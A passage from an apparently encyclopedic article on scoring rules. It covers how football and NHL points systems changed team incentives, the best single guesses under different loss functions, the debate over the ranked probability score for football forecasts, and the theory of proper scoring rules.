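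The evidence from Germany is much weaker. Lee and Parinduri used 9,560 games from 31 seasons of the Bundesliga, the country's top division. They fitted a smooth curve to the results over time and looked for a sudden jump between 1994–95 and 1995–96, when the rule changed. The share of games with a winner rose by about 1 percentage point, and teams scored about 0.02 more goals in the first half and 0.12 more in the second. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the estimates for goals are imprecise, so the study does not rule out a modest effect, such as an increase of a quarter of a goal per game.

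Teams losing at half-time scored 0.12 more goals in the second half, an increase of about 15%. The researchers examined more than a dozen outcomes and this was the only clear, significant change, so the result deserves some caution. They found no sign that teams leading at half-time scored less afterwards, in contrast to Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's finding for Spain.

In an earlier German study, Dilger and Geyer (2009) compared Bundesliga matches with cup matches and found that draws in the league became less common. Lee and Parinduri reply that the two competitions were already diverging before 1995, and that the league's share of draws did not fall immediately. They look for an immediate jump, though, so they could miss a change that took teams several years to learn. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta chose a later season to allow for such learning, whereas del Corral and colleagues argue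 that teams quickly copy any rival that finds a better strategy.

Studies of several countries differ on whether the change increased goals. According to Lee and Parinduri, Moschini examined 35 countries over 30 years and found more goals and fewer draws after the change. The effects were smaller in Europe, and the number of goals fell in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer* covers European leagues from 1990 to 1997 and reports fewer draws but no increase in goals. The teams that had relied most on draws changed the most, especially away from home.

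If level teams attack more and leading teams defend more, we would expect fewer draws but not more goals. The European evidence fits this account better than FIFA's hope for higher scores, although the size of the effect on draws remains uncertain.

### Ice hockey's point for an overtime loss

The National Hockey League (NHL) in North America also changed the value of a draw, but its change made it more attractive to be level at the end of regulation (normal playing time). The league used to give 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Teams level after regulation played five minutes of overtime, and the first goal won. Shmanske and Lowenthal (2007), in *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)*, explain that the league thought teams were too cautious in overtime because they feared losing the point they had. From the 1999–2000 season, a team that lost in overtime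 still got 1 point.

In overtime the new rule removed the cost of boldness. A loss now earned 1 point, the same as a tie, so any chance of scoring was worth taking. Before overtime it had the opposite effect. Let q be the chance that overtime produces a winner, and let s be a team's chance of scoring the deciding goal if there is one, whether in regulation time or overtime. A decision in regulation time is worth 2 × s points to the team on average, while reaching overtime is worth 1 + q × s. The team should prefer a decision in regulation time only if

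s > 1 / (2 − q).

If 40% of overtimes produce a winner, a team does better with a decision in regulation time than with overtime only if s, its chance of winning a decided game, is above 62.5%. Under the old rule, the threshold was 50%. Two equal teams can now expect 1.2 points each from overtime but only 1 each from a decision in regulation time, so both do better by playing safe until overtime begins.

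In *Fit to be Tied*, Abrevaya (2004) tested this with 7,821 regular-season games from 1995–96 to 2001–02. Overtime became more exciting, as the league had wanted, but more games reached it. According to Lillich, in a Purdue University news release about the study, the share of ties would have fallen from 14.1% to 11% if games had gone to overtime as often as before. The additional overtime games made the actual fall smaller. The league also reduced each side from five skaters to four in overtime, which could also have made play livelier. The increase in overtime games is better evidence of the points' effect, because the number of skaters in regulation time did not change.

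Abrevaya's theory implied that every team in a tied game should defend towards the end of regulation time. Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, questioned this and proposed an alternative model in which teams should not always defend. The inequality above gives one reason. A team with a 70% chance of scoring the deciding goal should attack, because it expects 1.4 points if the game is decided in regulation time and 1.28 if it goes to overtime.

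The incentive to wait became stronger in 2005–06, when the NHL abolished ties and introduced a shootout for games still level after overtime. Every game that went past regulation time was now worth 3 points in total, so a team with an even chance of winning in overtime or the shootout could expect 1.5. Such a team should take risks at the end of regulation only if it is more than three times as likely to score as to concede.

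A team may also care who receives the extra point. The NHL has two conferences, each with its own play-off places, so a point for an opponent from the other conference does less harm. In Easton and Rockerbie's model, from *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (2005), games between conferences produce more points on average than games within them. Carleton University's *Are economics driving NHL's shootout motives* reports that ties were indeed more common between conferences. It also cites Gabriel Desjardins's finding that teams in tied games scored few goals in the last minutes of regulation.

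A league can remove the reward for waiting by changing the points for results in regulation time or in overtime. One option is to give 3 points for a win in regulation time, as Swiss ice hockey has done. *NHL scoring*, a published letter that two spectators wrote to the NHL commissioner in December 2006, proposed instead giving 1 point to an overtime winner and none to the loser. The table shows how many points each of two equal teams can expect.

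| Rule | Points in regulation time | Points in overtime | Expected from a decision in regulation time | Expected from overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHL before 1999–2000 | 2–0 | 2–0, or 1–1 for a tie | 1 | 1 |
| NHL from 1999–2000, 40% of overtimes decided | 2–0 | 2–1, or 1–1 for a tie | 1 | 1.2 |
| NHL without ties | 2–0 | 2–1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three points for a regulation win | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
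| Proposal of 2006 | 2–0 | 1–0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Awarding three points for a win in regulation time gives equal teams no reason to wait for overtime, but it doesn't stop every team from defending. A team with a 40% chance of scoring the deciding goal expects 1.2 points if the game is decided in regulation time and 1.4 if it goes to overtime, where it is sure of at least one, so it should still try to hold out. Under the 2006 proposal, the same team expects 0.8 points from regulation time and 0.4 from overtime, so even the weaker side would want to settle the game before overtime.

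## Partial credit for near-misses

Many scoring rules give some credit for coming close. A contest to guess the number of sweets in a jar may reward only the exact number, or it may give larger prizes for closer guesses. The choice of rule affects which single number an agent should guess, even though her beliefs about the jar stay the same.

### The best single guess

Suppose a risk-neutral agent has to guess a quantity that she believes will be 1, 2, 3 or 10, with probabilities 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. One rule gives her a point for an exact guess and nothing otherwise. The other rules start from a fixed number of points and subtract a loss that grows with her error, so the guess with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected score.

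| Guess | Expected score, exact hits only | Expected loss, distance | Expected loss, squared distance | Expected loss, distance, underestimates cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40** | 3.15 | 25.05 | 12.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | **2.95** | 19.75 | 10.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3.05 | 16.45 | 9.35 |
| 4.15 | 0 | 3.51 | **15.13** | 8.78 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 5.85 | 49.35 | **5.85** |

If only exact hits count, she should guess 1, the mode, or most probable value. If the loss equals the distance between guess and outcome, she should guess 2, the median, where the cumulative probability reaches one half. If the loss is the squared distance, she should guess the mean, 4.15, even though she is certain the quantity will not be 4.15. If underestimates are penalized four times as heavily as overestimates, she should guess 10.

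To see why distance leads to the median, consider raising a guess x by a small amount d, without passing any of the possible values. Let F(x) be the probability that the quantity is x or lower. The loss rises by d if the quantity is x or lower and falls by d if it is higher, so the expected loss changes by

d × F(x) − d × (1 − F(x)) = d × (2 × F(x) − 1).

This is negative while F(x) is below one half, so she should keep raising her guess until F(x) is at least one half. In the example, F(1) is 0.40 and F(2) is 0.55, so she should guess 2.

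Unequal costs move the stopping point. If each unit of overestimate costs a and each unit of underestimate costs b, the change is d × (a × F(x) − b × (1 − F(x))), which is negative while

F(x) < b / (a + b).

Her best guess is the lowest value at which F reaches this fraction. Such a value is called a quantile, and the median is the quantile for one half. With a = 1 and b = 4, the fraction is 0.80. F(3) is 0.70, which is too low, so her best guess is 10. The fraction has the same form as the confidence threshold for answering a question, because each increase in her guess is a small bet that the quantity is higher still.

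An ice cream vendor faces the same problem when ordering stock. If a portion costs $1 and sells for $5, each unsold portion loses the vendor $1 and each missed sale loses $4 in profit. The vendor should order the 80% quantile of demand, which is enough to serve everyone with at least 80% probability.

For squared distance, the expected loss of a guess x is the variance of the quantity plus (x − mean)². She cannot change the variance, which is 15.13 here, so her best guess is the mean. The mean depends on the size of the extreme values. If the top value were 100 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 31.15, while the mode and median would stay at 1 and 2.

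Even a little credit for near-misses can change the best guess. If the exact-hit rule also gave the point for a guess within 1 of the outcome, the agent should switch from guessing 1 to guessing 2, which would earn the point with probability 0.70. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a temperature, such a rule needs some tolerance because an exact hit has zero probability.

### Guessing without knowing the rule

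Businesses often judge forecasts by percentage error, the distance between the guess and the outcome divided by the outcome. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it (Gneiting 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). Percentage error favours low guesses because the same distance counts for more when the outcome is small. In the example, the best guess falls to 1. Dividing by the guess instead of the outcome makes 10 the best guess, because the same distance then counts for less when the guess is large.

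Gneiting used a simulation to show how misleading such measures can be. Four forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always forecast the true mean for the day. The "optimist" always forecast 5, five times the long-run average, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. "Mr. Bayes" had the statistician's knowledge but also knew in advance which scoring rule would be used, and gave the best forecast under that rule.

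| Forecaster | Average squared distance | Average distance | Average distance ÷ outcome | Average distance ÷ guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician lost to the pessimist on two measures and to the optimist on another, although neither the pessimist nor the optimist knew anything about the day's prospects. The asset's value was usually low and occasionally very high, so its median was less than half its mean. Forecasting the mean therefore scored poorly under a rule based on distance.

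Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks forecasters for a single number should either announce the scoring rule beforehand or tell them which feature of their probability distribution to report, such as the mean, and then use a rule that makes that feature the best answer. Otherwise, two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers, and comparing their errors is a poor way to tell who knows more.

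Scoring rules of this kind cannot elicit some features of a belief, such as its variance. An agent who is sure the outcome will be 1 and an agent who is sure it will be 3 both have a variance of zero. If a rule made zero the best report for each of them, it would also be a best report for someone who thinks 1 and 3 equally likely, because her expected score for any report is the average of theirs. But her variance is 1. Gneiting proves that no such rule can elicit conditional value-at-risk either. This popular measure of financial risk is the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

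Football prediction games raise the same difficulty, because players have to name a single scoreline. Suppose a player thinks the home side has a 45% chance of winning and a 27% chance of drawing, and that the chance of a 1–1 score is 12% and of 1–0 is 11%. If only the exact score counts, she should predict 1–1. If the game gives 3 points for the exact score and 1 for the right result with the wrong score, she should predict 1–0, which is worth 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.51 for 1–1. *Evaluating Strange Forecasts* (Reade, Singleton and Brown, 2020) studies scoreline predictions for the English Premier League from competitions with different rules. It argues for judging such predictions by regression, which can test whether one set of forecasts adds information that another lacks.

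### Probabilities for ordered outcomes

An agent who reports a probability for every outcome no longer has to choose between the mode and the median. The rule can still take account of closeness. The best-known way to do so is the ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories. Put the r possible outcomes in order. Let P_i be the total probability that the forecast gives to the first i of them, and let O_i be 1 if the actual outcome is among those i and 0 if it is not. As a loss, the score is

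(1 / (r − 1)) × Σ (P_i − O_i)²,

where i runs from 1 to r − 1. For a football match the order is home win, draw, away win. Suppose two forecasters both give the home side a 50% chance but disagree about the rest, and the home side wins.

| Forecast (home, draw, away) | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score, as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.42 | −0.69 | 0.13 |
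| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.69 | 0.205 |

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened, so both forecasts get the same score. The quadratic loss adds up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, and it is also the same for both forecasts because 0.4 and 0.1 contribute the same amount in either order. The ranked score uses cumulative probabilities, which are 0.5 and 0.9 in the first forecast, for a loss of (0.5² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.13. In the second forecast they are 0.5 and 0.6, for a loss of (0.5² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.205.

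With three outcomes, the formula amounts to grading two yes-or-no questions: whether the home side wins and whether the away side wins. It omits the draw term from the quadratic loss and halves the rest. With two outcomes, no term is omitted and the ranked score is the same as the quadratic (Brier) score, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) shows for contests that cannot end in a draw.

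The ranked score gives credit for near-misses and is still strictly proper, meaning that an agent's true belief is the only report with the best expected score. This follows from the result for the mean. A variable that is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't has the event's probability as its mean, so an agent minimizes her expected squared distance on each question by reporting the probability she believes. An agent who believes the first forecast expects a loss of 0.17 if she reports it and 0.215 if she reports the second. An agent who believes the second expects a loss of 0.245 if she reports it and 0.29 if she reports the first.

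Credit for near-misses changes the agent's best answer when she must give a single guess. If she reports probabilities under a proper rule, her honest report is still best, and the credit affects only how forecasters rank against each other.

The rule does have to be proper. A cruder rule might score a forecaster by adding the probability she gave to the actual result and half of what she gave to any neighbouring result. Suppose she believes the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. She expects a score of 0.53 if she reports those probabilities, but 0.625 if she puts everything on a draw. She does better by backing the result she thinks least likely because a draw neighbours both of the others and so always earns at least half credit.

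An examiner who wants a single guess can also avoid the problem by asking for the agent's whole belief and working out the best guess from it herself. Gneiting proves that this turns any scoring rule for single guesses into a proper one. The agent then has no reason to misreport, although any other report that leads to the same guess would earn the same score.

### The dispute over football forecasts

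Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules*, argued that researchers had been grading football forecasts by unsuitable rules. Football results have an order, unlike lottery numbers, where a guess of 9 is no closer to a winning 10 than a guess of 49. If the home side leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. When the home side wins, a good rule should therefore penalize probability placed on an away win more than probability placed on a draw. Constantinou and Fenton reviewed the scoring rules in earlier football studies and found that none had this property, called sensitivity to distance.

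Constantinou and Fenton supported their case with five imaginary matches, each with two forecasts, a result and a judgement about which forecast was better. Only the ranked score agreed with all five judgements. The fifth match, a home win, is the most contentious. In the version that later critics discuss, its forecasts for a home win, draw and away win were (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first, even though it gave the home win a lower probability. They pointed to a gambler who bets against an away win and collects on a home win or a draw. The first forecast gave that bet a 90% chance of success, compared with 80% for the second.

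In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2021) rejects both the judgements and the method. One result cannot show which of two forecasts was better. If a home win really had a 90% chance, a forecast of 90% was better than a forecast of certainty, even if the home side went on to win. Wheatcroft observes that in the fifth match the first forecast would get the better ranked score even if a home win were certain, because the score gives credit for probability placed on a draw that could not happen. The first forecast's loss is also only slightly lower, at 0.097 against 0.100, and moving three percentage points in that forecast from the draw to the away win would reverse the order. Wheatcroft says that gamblers who want to bet against an away win should test forecasts of that event separately.

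He prefers a local rule, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. The result of a match is weak evidence of how likely the other results were, so he sees no basis for rewarding or punishing the probabilities given to them. For three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and shift.

Wheatcroft also ran two simulations to see how quickly each rule could identify a perfect forecaster. The first used the five imaginary matches, choosing one of the two forecasts at random and drawing the result from it. The perfect forecaster always gave the chosen forecast, and her rival always gave the other. The logarithmic score generally identified her most reliably. The ranked score did clearly worse than the other two rules in the fourth match, where the forecasts gave the home win the same probability and differed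 only in how they divided the remaining probability.

The pair of forecasts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has the same structure and shows why. A home win is equally likely under both, so it is no evidence for either, yet the ranked score penalizes the second by 0.075 more. A draw is four times as likely under the first, but the difference in penalty is the same. These differences even out over many matches, but they add noise. A rough calculation suggests that, in a test like Wheatcroft's, a 95% chance of picking the perfect forecaster requires about 20 matches with the ranked score and 12 with the logarithmic score.

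The second simulation took realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches and paired each true forecast with a similar but wrong one. When the two forecasts were very close, the logarithmic score did best, followed by the quadratic score and then the ranked score. When they were further apart, the logarithmic score still tended to do significantly better than the other two, which were about equal.

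This evidence is less decisive than it looks because the design favours the logarithmic score. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results were under each set of forecasts. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that no test is better than one based on this ratio at choosing between two fully specified hypotheses when one of them is true. But real forecasters are all wrong to some degree, and different proper rules can then favour different forecasters, even with unlimited data. Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast people should prefer.

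*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a simple example in favour of locality. Before an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, one person forecasts (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for a Brazilian win, a draw and a defeat, and another forecasts (0.55, 0.45, 0). Brazil win, but the quadratic score ranks the first person higher because the second put so much probability on a draw. MacKay finds this unfair and criticises the quadratic score for it. The ranked score puts the second person ahead, because it doesn't use the probability of a draw when Brazil win. The example also shows a drawback of the logarithmic score, which would have given the second person minus infinity if Ghana had won.

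Later work has not settled whether scoring rules should be sensitive to distance. The survey *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) calls this a topic of debate and advises researchers to choose a rule that suits their purpose. Football papers from 2026 differ in their main measure but tend to report several. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) uses the ranked score as its main measure because match results are ordered, while *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) relies mainly on a logarithmic loss. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) uses the ranked score as the standard measure but adds the logarithmic one in response to Wheatcroft.

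Wheatcroft has the stronger case when the aim is to find the better-informed of two football forecasters from a limited number of matches. The argument for the ranked score is stronger when people act on cut-offs. A doctor who refers every patient with disease of grade 3 or above needs the total probability of those grades, and the ranked score evaluates such totals directly. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) recommends it for grading medical images because reordering the grades doesn't change the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

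Closeness can also matter to buyers of forecasts. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) compares three forecasts of a wind farm's output, which could fall into any of five intervals. All three gave a probability of 0.6 to the middle interval, where the output fell. The first spread the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other four intervals, the second put it all on the two nearest, and the third on the two furthest. The quadratic score ranks the first forecast highest and ties the other two. Under the ranked score, their losses are 0.025, 0.02 and 0.04, so the second forecast comes first because its probability was concentrated closest to the actual output.

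## Scoring rules for probability forecasts

One natural scoring rule gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration. If she says that rain has a 60% chance, she scores 0.6 when it rains and 0.4 when it stays dry. A risk-neutral agent who believes that the probability of rain is 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports that rain is certain, she expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60.

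Let p be her belief and r her report. Her expected score is

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) = (1 − p) + r × (2p − 1),

which is a straight line in r. It rises if p is above one half and falls if p is below, so she should always report 1 or 0, and the examiner learns only which outcome she thinks more likely. Write x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it doesn't. The linear score is then 1 minus the distance between r and x, and distance leads to the median. The median of a variable that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise is 1.

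Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the same fault affects forecasts of quantities. Suppose an agent's belief about a quantity is a normal bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and her score is the height of her reported curve at the actual value. Her expected score is 0.28 if she reports honestly, but 0.38 if she claims that the value is certain to fall between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely, even though she gives that range a probability of only 38%. A score that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999 is similar, and Gneiting and Raftery note that it isn't proper either.

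### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write S(r, 1) for the score of a report r if the event happens and S(r, 0) for the score if it doesn't. An agent with belief p expects

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, reporting r = p maximizes the agent's expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Both definitions assume a risk-neutral agent, since a risk-averse one may misreport even under a proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery write that Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968, but that the idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

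A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score, for example, gives 1 point if the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. An agent who believes an outcome has probability 0.6 expects 0.6 points from reporting 0.6, and no other report has a higher expected score. But reporting 0.9 has the same expected score, so she has no incentive to report her exact probability.

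The quadratic score, 1 − (r − x)², is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the score otherwise. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the rule in 1950. His version sums the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every loss without changing the best report.

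The logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a belief strictly between 0 and 1, the expected score p × ln r + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r) changes with r at the rate

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r × (1 − r)).

The expected score rises with r while r is below p and falls once r is above it, so it peaks only at r = p. An agent who is certain also does best to report p, which is then 1 or 0, so the rule is strictly proper.

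A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, corrects the linear score by dividing it by √(r² + (1 − r)²), the length of an arrow from the origin to the point (r, 1 − r). The expected score equals the length of the arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is largest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only if r = p because the coordinates of each point add up to 1.

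The table gives the expected scores of an agent who believes 0.6.

| Report | Linear | Zero-one | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | **0.60** | **0.76** | **−0.673** | **0.721** |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | **0.60** | 0.67 | −0.984 | 0.641 |
| 1 | **0.60** | **0.60** | 0.60 | −∞ | 0.600 |

### The value function and its tangents

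Under any proper scoring rule, each report has an expected score that forms a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief p. For example, the quadratic rule gives the report 0.6 a score of 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the agent expects 0.64 + 0.2 × p from that report. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, describe a scoring rule as a menu of payoffs from which the agent chooses, and each line is one item on that menu.

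An agent chooses the line that is highest at her own belief. The value function G(p) is the height she reaches, so its graph is the upper edge of all the lines together. Such an edge can be straight or bend upwards, but it can never bend downwards, which makes G convex. Under a proper rule, the line for report r touches the graph of G at p = r and never rises above it, which makes it a tangent. The two scores for that report are the heights of the tangent at the right and left ends of the graph, where p is 1 and 0:

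S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of G at r.

For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p + p². At p = 0.6, G is 0.76 and its slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The tangent at that point equals 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.84 at p = 1 and 0.76 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.64 at p = 0, which are the two scores above. An agent who believes 0.8 but reports 0.6 has an expected score of 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80, the tangent's height at p = 0.8. An honest report would give her G(0.8) = 0.84. Her expected loss from misreporting is the gap of 0.04 between the curve and the tangent, which equals (0.8 − 0.6)².

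The construction also works in reverse, turning any convex curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1 into a scoring rule. The two scores for each report are the heights, at 0 and 1, of the curve's tangent at that report. Because a convex curve never falls below its tangents, no agent can raise her expected score by reporting something other than her belief. If the curve has no straight stretches, any other report strictly lowers her expected score. At a corner, several lines touch the curve without crossing it, and the rule can use any of them.

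By the theorem of McCarthy and Savage, a rule is proper if and only if its scores come from a convex function in this way, and strictly proper if and only if the function is strictly convex. John McCarthy published the theorem in a 1956 paper on the value of information. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised it using convex analysis, and Leonard Savage published his own version the same year. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes Gneiting and Raftery's later theorem as the complete characterisation. Their theorem covers forecasts of any kind of outcome and allows a score of minus infinity when a forecaster assigned zero probability to what happened.

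| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Value function G(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − r² | 1 − p + p² |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) | p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) |
| Zero-one | 1 if r is above 0.5 | 1 if r is below 0.5 | the larger of p and 1 − p |

All four value functions are lowest at p = 0.5, so an agent expects a better score when she is more certain of the outcome. The same rules can therefore also reward research. Gneiting and Raftery call G a generalised entropy. For the logarithmic score, G is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The gap between curve and tangent for this score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

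Different rules can lead to the same reports. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* treats two rules as equivalent if one is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. For example, adding 5 points on rainy days, whatever the forecast, gives an agent no reason to change her report, as long as her report cannot affect the weather. The bonus adds a straight line to G, which changes the curve's height and slope but not how sharply it bends, so the agent's incentives depend only on the bending.

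### The quadratic score as a set of bets

The bending can be interpreted directly in terms of penalties. Suppose a bookmaker sells contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys a contract at price q gains 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't. An agent who gives the event probability p expects to gain p − q, so she should buy when q is below p. She faces the same choice on an exam question where a right answer earns 1 − q, a wrong one loses q and a blank earns nothing. The confidence threshold for answering that question is q.

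Now let the bookmaker offer contracts at every price from 0 to 1 and ask the agent for a single number r. He sells her every contract priced below r and none above it. If he offers them at a density of two contracts per unit of price, her total profit is

∫ 2 × (x − q) dq, for q from 0 to r, = 2xr − r².

The quadratic score is 1 − (r − x)² = 2xr − r² + (1 − x²). The last term, 1 − x², is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, whatever the forecaster reports, so the score gives her the same incentives as the set of bets.

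In a simplified version, the bookmaker offers a fifth of a contract at each of ten prices, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. An agent who believes 0.6 wants to buy at the six prices from 0.05 to 0.55, for an expected profit of 0.36. If she reports 0.9, she also has to buy at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, where she expects to lose 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 per contract. This lowers her expected profit by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. If she reports 0.3, she misses the purchases at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, which also lowers her expected profit by 0.09. The quadratic score gives the same losses, since (0.9 − 0.6)² and (0.3 − 0.6)² both equal 0.09.

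The bets also explain why the linear score fails. Under that rule, every increase in the report buys more contracts at the same price of one half. An agent who believes the probability is 0.6 expects to profit from every contract, so she raises her report to 1. Under the quadratic rule, the price rises with each contract, so she stops buying when it reaches 0.6.

### Which confidence levels matter

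A bookmaker can also offer more contracts at some prices than at others. Let w(q) be the number he offers per unit of price around q. Compared with a perfect forecaster, an agent who reports r then loses

∫ (1 − q) × w(q) dq, for q from r to 1, if the event happens, and

∫ q × w(q) dq, for q from 0 to r, if it doesn't.

The first integral adds up the profits she missed on contracts she turned down, and the second adds up the prices of contracts she shouldn't have bought. With w = 2, the integrals equal (1 − r)² and r², the losses under the quadratic score.

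Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form and every choice of weights gives a proper rule. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had published a less general version in 1966. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of prices, however narrow, has some weight. Where the value function is smooth, w(q) is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends. The zero-one score puts all its weight on a price of one half, where its value function has a corner, so reports of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same score.

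The weights show which confidence levels matter under each rule. Because any rule can be multiplied by a constant, the table gives each weight relative to the weight at 0.5.

| Price or confidence threshold | Quadratic, w = 2 | Logarithmic, w = 1/(q(1 − q)) | Spherical, w = 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

The weights can also represent the people who use a forecast. Suppose a fruit grower can pay $20 to protect a $100 crop that frost would otherwise destroy. She should pay when the chance of frost is above 20%. Another grower with cheaper equipment might have a threshold of 5%. If many growers have equally valuable crops and thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster's quadratic loss is proportional to the money they lose by using the forecaster's predictions instead of perfect ones. The logarithmic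 score would suit a population with many more growers whose thresholds are near 0 or 1.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to single guesses of a quantity. It showed that every scoring rule for which the mean is the best guess is a mixture of simple investment decisions. In each decision, an investor can pay a fixed price for an unknown future revenue, and does so if the guess is higher than the price. Squared distance weights all prices equally. The paper proved a similar result for quantiles, using bets on whether the quantity will exceed a threshold.

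These mixtures explain why two proper rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. For example, suppose Anna and Beth forecast rain for the same 100 days, 50 of which turn out rainy. Anna forecasts a 99% chance of rain on 50 days and 1% on the rest. It rains on 46 of her 99% days and 4 of her 1% days. Beth forecasts 88% on 50 days and 12% on the rest, and it rains on 44 of her 88% days and 6 of her 12% days. Beth's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. Anna is overconfident, but she is better at telling rainy days from dry ones.

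| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Average quadratic score | **0.922** | 0.894 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.378 | **−0.367** |
| Total loss to a user with a threshold of 50% | **4.0** | 6.0 |
| Total loss to a user with a threshold of 95% | 4.0 | **2.5** |

A user who needs to be 95% sure of rain before acting would act on 50 days if she followed Anna's forecasts, and be wrong on four of them. If she followed Beth's, she would never act, which is better for her. Beth's forecasts are also better for all other thresholds between 92% and 99%, and for those between 1% and 8%. Anna's are better for every threshold from 8% to 92%. The logarithmic score puts enough weight on the extreme thresholds to reverse the ranking.

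If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, she does at least as well under every proper rule. To check this, Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in a plot they call a Murphy diagram. They cite a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert that a forecaster who knows everything another knows will do at least as well at every threshold if both make ideal use of their information, but they point out that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

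### The cost of overconfidence

The three strictly proper rules differ most for reports near 0 and 1. The table shows how much expected score an agent who assigns an event a probability of 0.90 loses by reporting a different probability.

| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.0306 | 0.0065 |
| 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.1445 | 0.0046 |
| 0.999 | 0.0098 | 0.3666 | 0.0054 |
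| 1 | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.0055 |

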